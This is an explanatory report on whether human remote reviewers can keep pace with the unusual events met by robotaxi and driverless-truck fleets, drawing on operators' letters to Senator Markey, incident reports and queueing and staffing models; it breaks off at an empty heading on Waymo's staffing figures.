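# Can people review the unusual events that autonomous systems meet? Volume, speed, escalation and sampling

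## What human review of unusual events involves

Human review of unusual events means having a person judge situations that an autonomous system cannot settle alone. Robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery drones and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user) do most of their work without a person directing each step, and many of the companies that run them keep people on hand for the rest. Experts disagree about whether those people can keep up as fleets grow and move into more varied places. The most detailed public evidence is about robotaxis, partly because regulators and legislators have pressed their operators for information.

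### One request from start to finish

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a typical case in *Fleet response* (2024). A car approaches a construction site where cones in an odd pattern suggest that a lane shifts or closes. The driving software cannot determine which lane is affected, so it sends a remote worker the question "Which lane do the cones close?"

Letters that seven operators sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff, describe more clearly what happens next. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the driverless-truck company Aurora, and Ryan McNamara, head of operations, answered for Waymo. At Waymo, software assigns the request to a free agent certified to handle that type. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors detect, and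 can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent then marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.

The car's software checks the advice against its surroundings and may reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path, so the car waited until the road was clear before going ahead. If the car stays stuck, a roadside crew comes to drive it away. McNamara says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

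Other operators arrange the steps differently. A car from Motional, a robotaxi developer, typically stops first and sends a proposed plan with its question. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two successive lane changes around a blocked pickup area.

A reviewer is a person who judges an event while it is happening or afterwards. Escalation means passing an event from the system to a reviewer, or from one reviewer to a more qualified one. Waymo, for example, has a second tier of more qualified reviewers, the Event Response Team, whose senior US staff deal with collisions, police and towing.

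### What counts as unusual

An unusual event is a situation that the developers did not build or test the system well enough to handle with confidence, whether or not the system detects the difficulty. A car that stops at a closed lane and sends a question has met an unusual event, and so has a car that drives into the lane without slowing.

Unusual events can happen inside a system's stated limits. Developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among those conditions. Heavy snow may put a car outside its domain, but oddly placed cones on a street it drives every day can leave it unable to work out how to proceed while still inside the domain.

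A fault, by contrast, is a malfunction that keeps the driving system or another part of the vehicle from working reliably. A dead camera is a fault, but every camera may be working perfectly when a car meets the odd cones. A crash is an outcome, and it can happen too fast for review to play any part. *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, from the Santa Monica Daily Press, describes a student who crossed quickly between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck her. A remote agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the curb. Waymo intends the software on board, not its requests for help, to prevent collisions in real time.

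Other requests are routine. Waymo's agents check whether a cabin is clean or empty, and the cars also send questions as a precaution when the software could confidently proceed. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the number of unusual events. It includes these routine requests and leaves out missed events, which are events that needed review but that the system did not escalate.

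### Forms of review and degrees of control

Some reviewers watch a system continuously and decide when to step in. California's test drivers do this from the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. Other reviewers answer requests, and the system determines when to involve them. Waymo stresses in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not monitor any vehicle continuously, and Tesla's staff connect to a car only when internal software assigns them a case. Reviewers can also examine records afterwards. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility, a robotaxi and shuttle operator in Michigan, records its agents' screens and turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations.

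A person who watches the whole journey can catch an event that the system fails to flag, but watching takes up their attention throughout. A person who answers requests doesn't have to watch constantly, but can help only if the system sends a request. Examining records happens too late to affect the event itself, though it can reveal missed events if the examiner looks beyond the logged requests. The audits in the letters to Markey mostly concern sessions in which an agent took part, because he had asked about those, so they are more relevant to the quality of answers than to missed events.

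Reviewers also differ in how much control they have. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice while the system keeps control of the vehicle. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates it directly. California's draft rules make the same distinction. Six of the seven operators told Markey that their staff do not drive the cars remotely. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, starting when the car is stopped or barely moving and never above 10 mph. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving. A remote driver needs a fast, unbroken connection and must attend to one vehicle, while an adviser can tolerate some delay and move on to the next request.

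Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that the distinction is very important. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. An incident in Austin, described below, partly supports him. The car kept control throughout, but a reviewer's one-word answer still led it past a stopped school bus.

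How long a system can wait for an answer depends on its safe fallback, a state it can reach without help and stay in at low risk. Vehicle standards call this a minimal risk condition. According to Interiano, an Aurora truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. But stopping is not always safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says that a car arguably falls short of Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Level 4 is the industry's grade for vehicles that never need a person to take over in the conditions they are designed for.

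### Five conditions for feasible review

Review can do its job only if five things are true together:

1. Flagging: the system flags the events that need review.
2. Capacity: enough qualified reviewers are available, at peaks as well as on average.
3. Timing: answers arrive before the system needs them.
4. Correctness: answers are right often enough, given the harm that a wrong one can do.
5. Checking: someone examines unflagged events well enough to know whether the flagging works.

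Waymo's trouble with freeway construction illustrates the risk of poor flagging. In spring 2026 its software failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A passenger in one car saw the signs, the lights and the police while the car, by his account, sped up. Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software and resumed in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. It is unclear from the press accounts whether any of these cars requested help. But software that does not recognize a closure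 cannot request help with it, so having more reviewers available would not solve the problem.

The reviewing capacity needed depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one occupies a reviewer, known as the handling time. The arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time gives the offered load, which is the average number of reviewers the requests keep busy. If 120 requests arrive in an hour and each takes two minutes, the offered load is four. This average is a poor guide to a surge, when a shared cause produces many requests within a short time. During a San Francisco power failure in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dark traffic signals that a backlog formed and answers came late, according to a company statement that Smith quotes.

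Even when enough reviewers are available, an answer can come too late. Response time runs from the request to the delivery of the answer and includes transmission, queueing and thinking. Network latency, which is only the transmission delay, is usually a small part of it. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. A truck at 65 mph reaches a blocked lane 200 meters ahead in about seven seconds. Advice that takes ten seconds is useless unless the truck can safely slow down or stop in the meantime. People outside the vehicle may also need a quick response. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) treats one such emergency as evidence that remote supervision has limits when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention.

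Human review can fail because the reviewer answers incorrectly, even when the system has flagged the event, a reviewer is free and the car is waiting at a standstill. This happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, according to federal investigators' preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

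Checking belongs on the list because outsiders did much to bring the wider school-bus problem to public notice. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes in the school year by the time of Waymo's December recall. Some of those cars may have sent a question first, as the one in January did, but an operator that examined only requests would have missed any that did not. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles failing to stop. Flooded streets and closed ramps have no such cameras, and an operator could easily mistake a low number of requests for good driving.

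Small shortfalls at each step compound. Suppose a fleet flags 95% of the events that need review, 95% of those get an answer in time, and 95% of the timely answers are right. Then about 86% of the events that need review get a correct answer in time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A lack of capacity lengthens the queue, which lowers the second figure. Checking is not part of this calculation, but without it nobody knows the first figure. A good safe fallback makes capacity and timing less critical, because a car parked off the road can wait for an answer. It does not help with events the system never flagged, and it helps little when the system accepts a wrong answer.

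### Why people disagree about growth

The pessimist's argument begins with fleet size. If each vehicle meets unusual events at a steady rate, ten times as many vehicles will meet ten times as many events. New places also bring new kinds of event. Freeway service exposed Waymo's cars to freeway construction zones, and in May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Adding reviewers takes longer than copying software. Motional takes about 60 days to train an agent. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request and again every six months, so greater variety could leave fewer people qualified for any one question. Koopman argues in The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* that even advanced systems cannot predict every situation on the road, and that people will have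 a part in the safety of these vehicles for the foreseeable future.

The optimist argues that the rate of requests falls over time. McNamara writes that better software has materially reduced Waymo's requests per mile and that he expects this to continue, though he withholds the figures as trade secrets. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which it credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These figures are shares, so they show that one kind of problem has receded but not how the total has changed. The optimist also points out that vehicles share reviewers, with about 70 Waymo agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. On this view, most events can wait, because the car either resolves the problem itself or holds a safe position until someone answers.

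Both sides can accept that the number of requests equals the miles driven times the requests per mile, so a fleet that drives ten times as far needs a 90% fall in the rate to keep the total level. They disagree about whether the rate will fall that fast while the fleet keeps entering new places. They can also disagree about how to interpret a fall, since requests per mile decline when the software handles more events well and also when it fails to flag them.

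## How many unusual events occur and how varied they are

No one publishes a count of unusual events. Companies, regulators and city agencies count other things that overlap with them, and two of these counts can differ enormously even for the same company's cars.

### What the different counts measure

Five counts come up often, and people sometimes quote one as if it were another.

| Count | What adds one to it | What it leaves out or mixes in |
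|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | The driving software opens a session with a remote agent | Includes routine and precautionary questions; leaves out missed events |
| Answered requests | An agent sends advice | Leaves out requests that the software settled before anyone replied |
| Disengagements | A test driver takes over, or the automated driving switches off | Covers test driving rather than paid driverless rides |
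| Stoppage events | A car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance | Leaves out short stops, and cars that keep moving when they should stop |
| Crashes | A car hits something, or something hits it | Leaves out every event that ends without contact |

Waymo's software settles most of its questions before an agent replies, so the number of answered requests can be much smaller than the number of requests. In its letters to the seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input alters the car's driving plan. That share would miss some sessions in which the reviewer mattered, because some cars propose their own plan and wait for an agent to approve it.

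Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study reported in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The institute counted only collisions to which police would normally respond.

The same fleet looked much worse during the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, when stranded cars obstructed traffic. Crash counts don't include a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes unless someone hits it. At a regulator's conference the following month, Waymo declined to say publicly how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later released the stoppage data for that outage in a filing, but maintained in the same filing that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports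 are confidential. The filing also raises the definitional question of whether an agent's help during a stop was necessary for the car to proceed.

Before the California Public Utilities Commission adopted new reporting rules, it did not require companies to submit detailed information about stoppages. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told federal regulators that, by 16 August 2023, its transport agency had processed reports of 431 separate incidents with driverless cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The incidents ranged from blocking a lane for minutes or hours to failing to give way to emergency vehicles. The true number was probably higher, because the tally depended on passers-by and city staff choosing to report what they saw.

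The widest gap between two counts for one company is several years old. In BusinessLIVE's *A secret weapon for self-driving car start-ups* (2021), a reprinted Reuters article, a former Waymo operator who took part in San Francisco tests that year said he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

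Markey's staff compared the two figures in a footnote and said the reason for the difference was unclear. They described the man as a remote operator, but Reuters called him a safety operator who was part of the road tests, so his interventions should not be read as requests for remote help. Some of the gap may come from comparing different years, or from a company reporting only the interventions it considers necessary for safety. But one of his examples was a car that failed to stop fast enough for a red light, and intervening in that case would be hard to dismiss as a precaution. He was a single anonymous source, and the discrepancy remains unexplained and does not show how Waymo's cars drive now.

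### Published and withheld rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies for the number of remote sessions per vehicle-mile or per trip. All seven companies refused to disclose it, according to the first finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's analysis of the replies.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing the figures. Interiano wrote for Aurora only that the frequency "varies". Tesla did not address the question and cited trade secrets for whatever it left unanswered. Nuro, which develops self-driving software for carmakers and ride services, cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. May Mobility argued that its rate changes continually and that comparisons could mislead because companies define these measures differently. Waymo has the figures, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, but it said that they would show competitors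 how its engineering is progressing.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy and that the public should know how much the cars depend on people. McNamara, answering for Waymo, says the raw number of requests is not material to judging the driving system, because many requests are precautionary and most resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to treating requests as failures, but a much weaker reason for withholding the number that agents answer, since that number excludes requests that resolved themselves. May Mobility's objection, similarly, is an argument for a common definition.

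The most specific public rates are historical and come from Cruise. In 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded to a New York Times report that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. He wrote that people remotely assisted Cruise's cars 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. According to Teslarati, he also said that the Times figure counted sessions that the cars had started, many of which ended before a person looked at them. A spokesperson later said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

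A car can get help 2–4% of the time and also open a session every four or five miles, though the first figure makes it sound more independent. At an average of 12 mph, the car takes 20 to 25 minutes to travel that far. Between 2% and 4% of that time is roughly 24 seconds to a minute, a plausible length for one session.

The only clue to how often Waymo's vehicles request help is indirect. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* cites Waymo's disclosure that about 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which limits how much help they can give. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week at the time. Agents could therefore spend at most about 10.6 seconds per mile on requests. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles.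 The real rate could be far lower, since agents also wait for work and some deal with collisions and towing, but the staffing figure alone cannot rule out a rate as high as the one Cruise gave.

### Whether the total grows with the miles

When a fleet's mileage grows sixfold, its total number of unusual events falls only if the number per mile drops by more than 83%.

Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* reports that commercial driverless rides in the state grew sixfold, from fewer than 200,000 in May 2024 to more than 1.2 million in December 2025. If miles grew in step with rides, the number of unusual events per mile would have had to halve about every seven months for the total to stay the same.

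Growth in rides then slowed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 Waymo rides for September 2026, about 27% more than the December total, although the December figure covers all companies. If the rate of unusual events had fallen by roughly a fifth over those nine months, their number would not have risen.

Ride counts are an imperfect measure of miles driven, however. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger, and an empty car can also meet a closed lane. If the empty share of a fleet's miles rises from 40% to 50%, the fleet drives 20% more miles per ride, so the number of unusual events can grow faster than ridership.

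McNamara wrote in his letter for Waymo that the frequency of requests "does not grow in a 1-1 ratio with vehicle miles", which is plausible, but he gave no figure. Almost any improvement would make his statement true. If miles grow tenfold and the rate of requests per mile falls by 10%, requests grow ninefold. If the rate falls by half, requests grow fivefold, and if it falls by 95%, they drop to half their old level. Waymo would need nine times as many agents in the first case and could reassign half of them in the last.

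To test the claim, an outsider would need the rate at two dates for the same cities, because a fleet-wide average also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo served six US cities in February 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it served 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, having just launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. If a company's cars sent one request every 50 miles in cities they know well and one every 10 miles in new ones, and a fifth of its miles were in new cities, the fleet would average one request every 28 miles, a rate 80% higher than in the familiar cities alone. The average rate could therefore rise even while the rate in every city was falling. Conversely, a company that adds most of its cars in places where they already send few requests will see its average rate fall even if the software never improves.

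Companies may also stop trying to lower the rate. Vogt wrote that Cruise's rate was already low enough that reducing it further would not save much, and that it was useful to have people review certain situations. A company that thinks this way will stop when another engineer costs more than the reviewer time they would save. The rate could then level off while companies drive more miles.

### The long tail of rare types

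The volume and variety of unusual events are separate problems, and a fleet operator can make progress on one without the other. A thousand requests about double-parked vans need a lot of reviewers, but one short course could prepare them all. If those requests were about a thousand different situations, the reviewers would need more preparation, even if the total workload were the same.

Unusual events probably have a long tail, meaning that a few types account for most of them while a great many other types are each very rare. Motional gives the example of a water main that bursts and floods the roadway. Few cars will ever meet one, but there are thousands of other events that rare, and a large fleet meets some of them every day.

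Engineers have reason to fix the most common types of event first, which tends to leave a more varied remainder. The fall in static obstacles' share of Motional's remote interactions, from about 90% to about 6%, is consistent with this but doesn't show how the total changed. Suppose a given distance produced 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them involving static obstacles. If other kinds stayed equally frequent per mile, the same distance would now produce fewer than 11 interactions, a fall of 89%. If the total instead stayed at 100, the other kinds rose from 10 to 94. Motional has not said which is closer to the truth.

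Crash locations offer a little evidence about how scattered unusual events are. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of California filings, lists 266 Waymo collisions in the last quarter of 2025. The five worst hotspots accounted for only 26 of them, so a handful of bad junctions doesn't explain most of the collisions. Four of the five had not been among the worst the quarter before, but with about five collisions in each, the ranking could have changed by chance. Collisions in different places can also be the same type of event.

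How likely is it that the next event will be of a type nobody has recorded? The Good-Turing estimate answers this from the log of past events. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If 10,000 events include 150 types that appear once, the chance is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. A fleet that meets 500 events a day would then meet seven or eight of a new type daily.

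If one event is picked at random from the log, its type is missing from the rest of the log only if that type appears once. The chance of picking such an event is exactly N₁/N. The picked event stands in for the next one, and the rest of the log stands in for past experience. Strictly, this gives the chance of a new type after N − 1 events instead of N, but in a log of 10,000 the difference is negligible.

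As a fleet logs more events, the chance that the next one is of a new type falls, though often slowly. In one simple model of a long tail, the number of types grows with the square root of the number of events. A log of 10,000 events with 150 types that appear exactly once would then contain about 300 types, and about 950 once it reached 100,000 events. The chance that the next event is of a new type would fall from 1.5% to about 0.5%. But if the fleet had also grown and met 5,000 events a day instead of 500, it would meet about 24 events of a new type each day, up from seven or eight. If the real tail is thinner than the model assumes, the daily number could fall instead, and finding out would require the companies' logs.

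The estimate has weaknesses that matter here:

- It depends on how finely someone sorts the events. If every odd arrangement of cones is its own type, there will be far more types that appear once than if all of them count as "lane closure".
- It covers only recorded events. Missed events are absent from the log, and they are likely to include some of the very types the estimate is about.
- A surge distorts it. Add 5,000 requests about dark traffic signals to the log in the example and the estimate drops from 1.5% to 1%, although the fleet has become no better prepared for anything else.
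- It takes no account of harm. The next new type might be a sofa on the verge or a downed power line.

### What a new city or climate changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix of situations as past ones. This stops being true when a fleet moves to a new city. A log from Phoenix contains little of the snow that the fleet would meet in Denver or the tropical downpours it would meet in Tampa. Starting freeway service or making a major change to the software can also alter the mix.

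Some events, such as meeting a double-parked van, are much the same everywhere, so a fleet entering a new city doesn't have to learn everything again. The chance that the next event there will be of an entirely new type is estimated as the number of types seen once in that city and never elsewhere, divided by the number of events in that city alone. If the first 200 events in Denver include 12 such types, the chance is 6%, four times the figure for the established fleet. Pooling the Denver events with the 10,000 others would give an estimate of about 1.6%, which hides almost all of the difference. A company that looks only at its national log could therefore conclude that it had seen nearly everything, even though new types were much more common in the city it had just entered.

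Agents need more training as new types of event appear. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its agents additional training when it expands the area its cars serve, and Motional holds continuing training on new and changing scenarios. But Waymo's simulation exercises play back real recorded events, so agents cannot use them to practise on a type of event until a car has met it. Instructors can invent cases, but only ones they think of. And if a type occurs only once a year across the whole fleet, almost no agent will see it often enough to become familiar with it.

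New types also take longer to handle. The agent has to work out what is happening, may find that no procedure covers it, and may need to pass it to someone more senior. If familiar requests take 30 seconds and new ones take ten minutes, a 1.5% share of new ones raises the average handling time to about 39 seconds. At 6%, the share in the Denver example, the average is about 64 seconds, so the same number of requests requires more than twice as many reviewers as it would if every request were familiar.

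## How many systems one reviewer can serve

Remote review saves labor only if each reviewer serves more than one vehicle. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, points out that a company with one remote operator per vehicle gains nothing over putting a driver in each vehicle, except that it can pay lower wages elsewhere. How many vehicles a reviewer can serve depends largely on how the company organizes the work. A reviewer may look after a fixed group of vehicles, which is the case robotics researchers have studied most, or join a pool that answers requests from a whole fleet, as in a call center.

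### One person and a fixed group

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it performing acceptably again.

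fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten. Nine robots run by themselves while the person deals with the tenth, which is why the formula adds one.

Neglect time is fairly easy to measure. An experimenter puts the robot in a random place, gives it a random goal and times how long it keeps making adequate progress. Interaction time is harder to measure, because most of it is thinking and nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measured fan-out and the time that robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

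The estimate is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its neglect time rises although it gets no more done. Similarly, a robotaxi in slow traffic may send few requests per hour, and a company could raise its number of cars per reviewer by driving them less, which is a reason to prefer requests per mile. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, since the person has more of them to keep in mind.

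Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person can handle. Their model separates the time a robot can run unaided from the time the person thinks it can. Someone who distrusts a capable robot will check it too early and waste attention. The less accurate the person's estimate, the further the achieved fan-out fell below what the robot's real ability allowed.

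### Waiting, and failing to notice

A person can solve only one hard problem at a time, so a second robot that needs help has to wait. It may also wait because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

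In the example above, one minute of waiting for each minute of interaction cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5, and two minutes cut it to 4.

To find out how much waiting really happens, they had 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and the people changed the plans when threats or targets changed. Three people used each of four interfaces. The simplest showed the schedule as a text table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and the other with 13.

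Queueing delays averaged 35 seconds, and working out and sending a solution averaged 82 seconds. Delays from failing to notice that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the most automated interface and by up to 67% with the others.

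More help from the computer didn't always improve people's performance. One interface highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but people using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

With three people per interface, the differences between interfaces are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also intended their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. They could not isolate the time a person takes to reorient after switching drones. Scholtz treated this time as a separate quantity in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*.

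The number of driverless cars one person can watch seems similarly limited. *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) reports a Coventry University study in which experienced drivers watched between three and nine simulated cars and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars. Performance held steady up to seven and dropped considerably at nine. With only three cars, some people called for intervention too often. The participants had little experience of monitoring, so trained staff might manage more.

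A system in which cars request help is designed to remove the largest delay that Cummings and Mitchell measured, which is the time a person takes to notice that a car is in trouble. This is the main reason a request-based fleet can have far more vehicles per person than these experiments suggest. The benefit applies only to events that the car reports. If the car misses an event, nobody is watching, and the event can go on for much longer than 264 seconds.

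### Sharing reviewers across a fleet

The calculation for a pool of reviewers starts with the offered load, which is the average number of reviewers kept busy. If 100 vehicles each send one request an hour and each request takes a reviewer 30 seconds, the reviewers have 3,000 seconds of work an hour. The offered load is therefore 3,000/3,600, or 0.83.

This is an application of Little's law, which relates three averages:

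average number present = arrival rate × average time each one stays

The law holds for almost any system that is stable over the long run, no matter how irregularly requests arrive. It gives the offered load when applied to the requests that reviewers are handling, and the average number waiting when applied to the requests in the queue.

In the same framework, fan-out is the fleet size at which the offered load is one, which is 120 vehicles in this example. A single reviewer with 100 vehicles would be within that limit, but the average request would wait two and a half minutes, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to handle them.

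The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives the chance that a request has to wait. With c reviewers, an offered load of a and an average handling time of h:

chance of waiting = T / (S + T)

where S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

and T = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

average wait over all requests = chance of waiting × h / (c − a)

With two reviewers and a load of 0.83, S is 1.83 and T is about 0.60. The chance that a request has to wait is 0.60/2.43, or about 25%. The average wait is about 6 seconds over all requests and about 26 seconds over those that wait. A third reviewer would cut the share that wait to 6% and the average wait over all requests to less than a second.

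The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones.
- Any reviewer can take any request, and each request occupies one reviewer.
- Requests wait in order until someone answers, and none drops out.
- The offered load is less than the number of reviewers. Otherwise the queue keeps growing.

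The rate of requests varies over the day, so a company has to do the calculation separately for each period. If the 100 vehicles each send two requests an hour at the evening peak, the load doubles to 1.67. The two reviewers are still enough in principle, but the average wait rises from 6 seconds to 68.

Rare, difficult events also lengthen waits more than their share of the requests suggests. In the earlier example, a 1.5% share of ten-minute requests raised the average handling time only from 30 to 39 seconds. But while one of the two reviewers spends ten minutes on a request, the other must handle everything else alone. A standard correction for uneven handling times puts the average wait at roughly half a minute, about five times the original figure.

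Other departures from the assumptions shorten the queue. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, so many requests would leave the queue early. Such a request still takes some of an agent's time if the agent has begun looking at the scene before the car resolves it.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (*Beyond Safety Drivers*, 2020) drop the assumption that each request occupies one reviewer. In the system they consider, a car sends several versions of what may happen next, and a different person answers each one before the car gets there. One car can briefly occupy many people, so they model requests that arrive in batches. They still conclude that a remote center would need substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, given how well the technology already performed. Sending the same question to several people in a batch can also check answers,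 but asking two people every question doubles the offered load.

### Why larger pools need less spare capacity

A company that grows from 100 vehicles to 10,000 doesn't need 100 times as many reviewers. If each vehicle still sends one request an hour and each request still takes 30 seconds, Erlang C gives these results:

| Vehicles | Offered load | Reviewers | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests | Vehicles per reviewer | Time each reviewer is busy |
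|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 2 | 25% | 6 seconds | 50 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds | 83 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 93 | about 20% | 0.6 seconds | 108 | 90% |

The number of vehicles per reviewer more than doubles from the first row to the last because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a large fleet, not because the software improves.

With plenty of reviewers, the number who are busy at any moment varies around the offered load, and the typical size of that variation is the square root of the load. This leads to the rule known as square-root staffing:

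reviewers ≈ a + β√a

Here β sets the quality of service, and a value of about 1 leaves roughly a fifth of requests waiting. At a load of 83, the square root is about 9, so the company needs nine or ten spare reviewers. If the load grows a hundredfold, the number of spare reviewers needs to grow only tenfold.

The rule does not account for fatigue. In the largest fleet in the table, reviewers are busy 90% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those operators supervised vehicles continuously, and the threshold may be different for people answering short questions. If it were the same, 10,000 vehicles would need 119 reviewers, or one for every 84 vehicles. That ratio is hardly better than the one for the fleet of 1,000, so most of the gain from pooling would be reached by 1,000 vehicles.

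At that staffing level, almost no request would wait, as long as requests arrived independently. Above an offered load of six or seven, the 70% limit requires more people than square-root staffing does. A large operator's staffing needs would then depend less on ordinary randomness than on how hard people can work and how much reserve the operator keeps for surges.

Breaks increase the number of people needed. Most agents at May Mobility are on shift from 9:45 am to 6 pm, with a half-hour lunch and 50 minutes of short breaks, according to its letter to Markey. They work for about 84% of the shift, so keeping 93 desks occupied would take about 111 people on shift.

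### When reviewers are not interchangeable

A pool of reviewers works best when any of them can answer any request. Suppose the company with 10,000 vehicles divides requests equally among ten types, with a separate team for each. Each team then has a load of 8.3 and needs 12 people to give similar service. The company now needs 120 reviewers instead of 93, which brings it back to 83 vehicles per reviewer.

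Waymo's 70 agents don't form a single pool, because the company uses separate certificates and has an Event Response Team. The loss of efficiency may be small if most agents hold certificates for all the common requests. Even a little cross-training helps a lot, because a few people who can move between teams can help several of them handle peaks in demand.

A greater variety of events raises the number of people needed, even when the number of requests stays the same, because someone qualified must be available for each type. A type of event that occupies someone for only three minutes an hour has an offered load of 0.05, but keeping one qualified person on duty around the clock takes slightly more than four employees working 40-hour weeks. The cost is much lower if that person also answers ordinary requests, but a rare request may then arrive while they are busy.

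Companies can recover some of the advantage of a large pool by linking their centers. McNamara writes that Waymo automatically reassigns work if one of its four centers has an outage. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time, and can transfer sessions between centers, bring in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. Unlike the other measures, reducing the number of robotaxis lowers the load itself, so when there are too few reviewers, their number determines the size of the fleet.

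### Waymo's staffing figures

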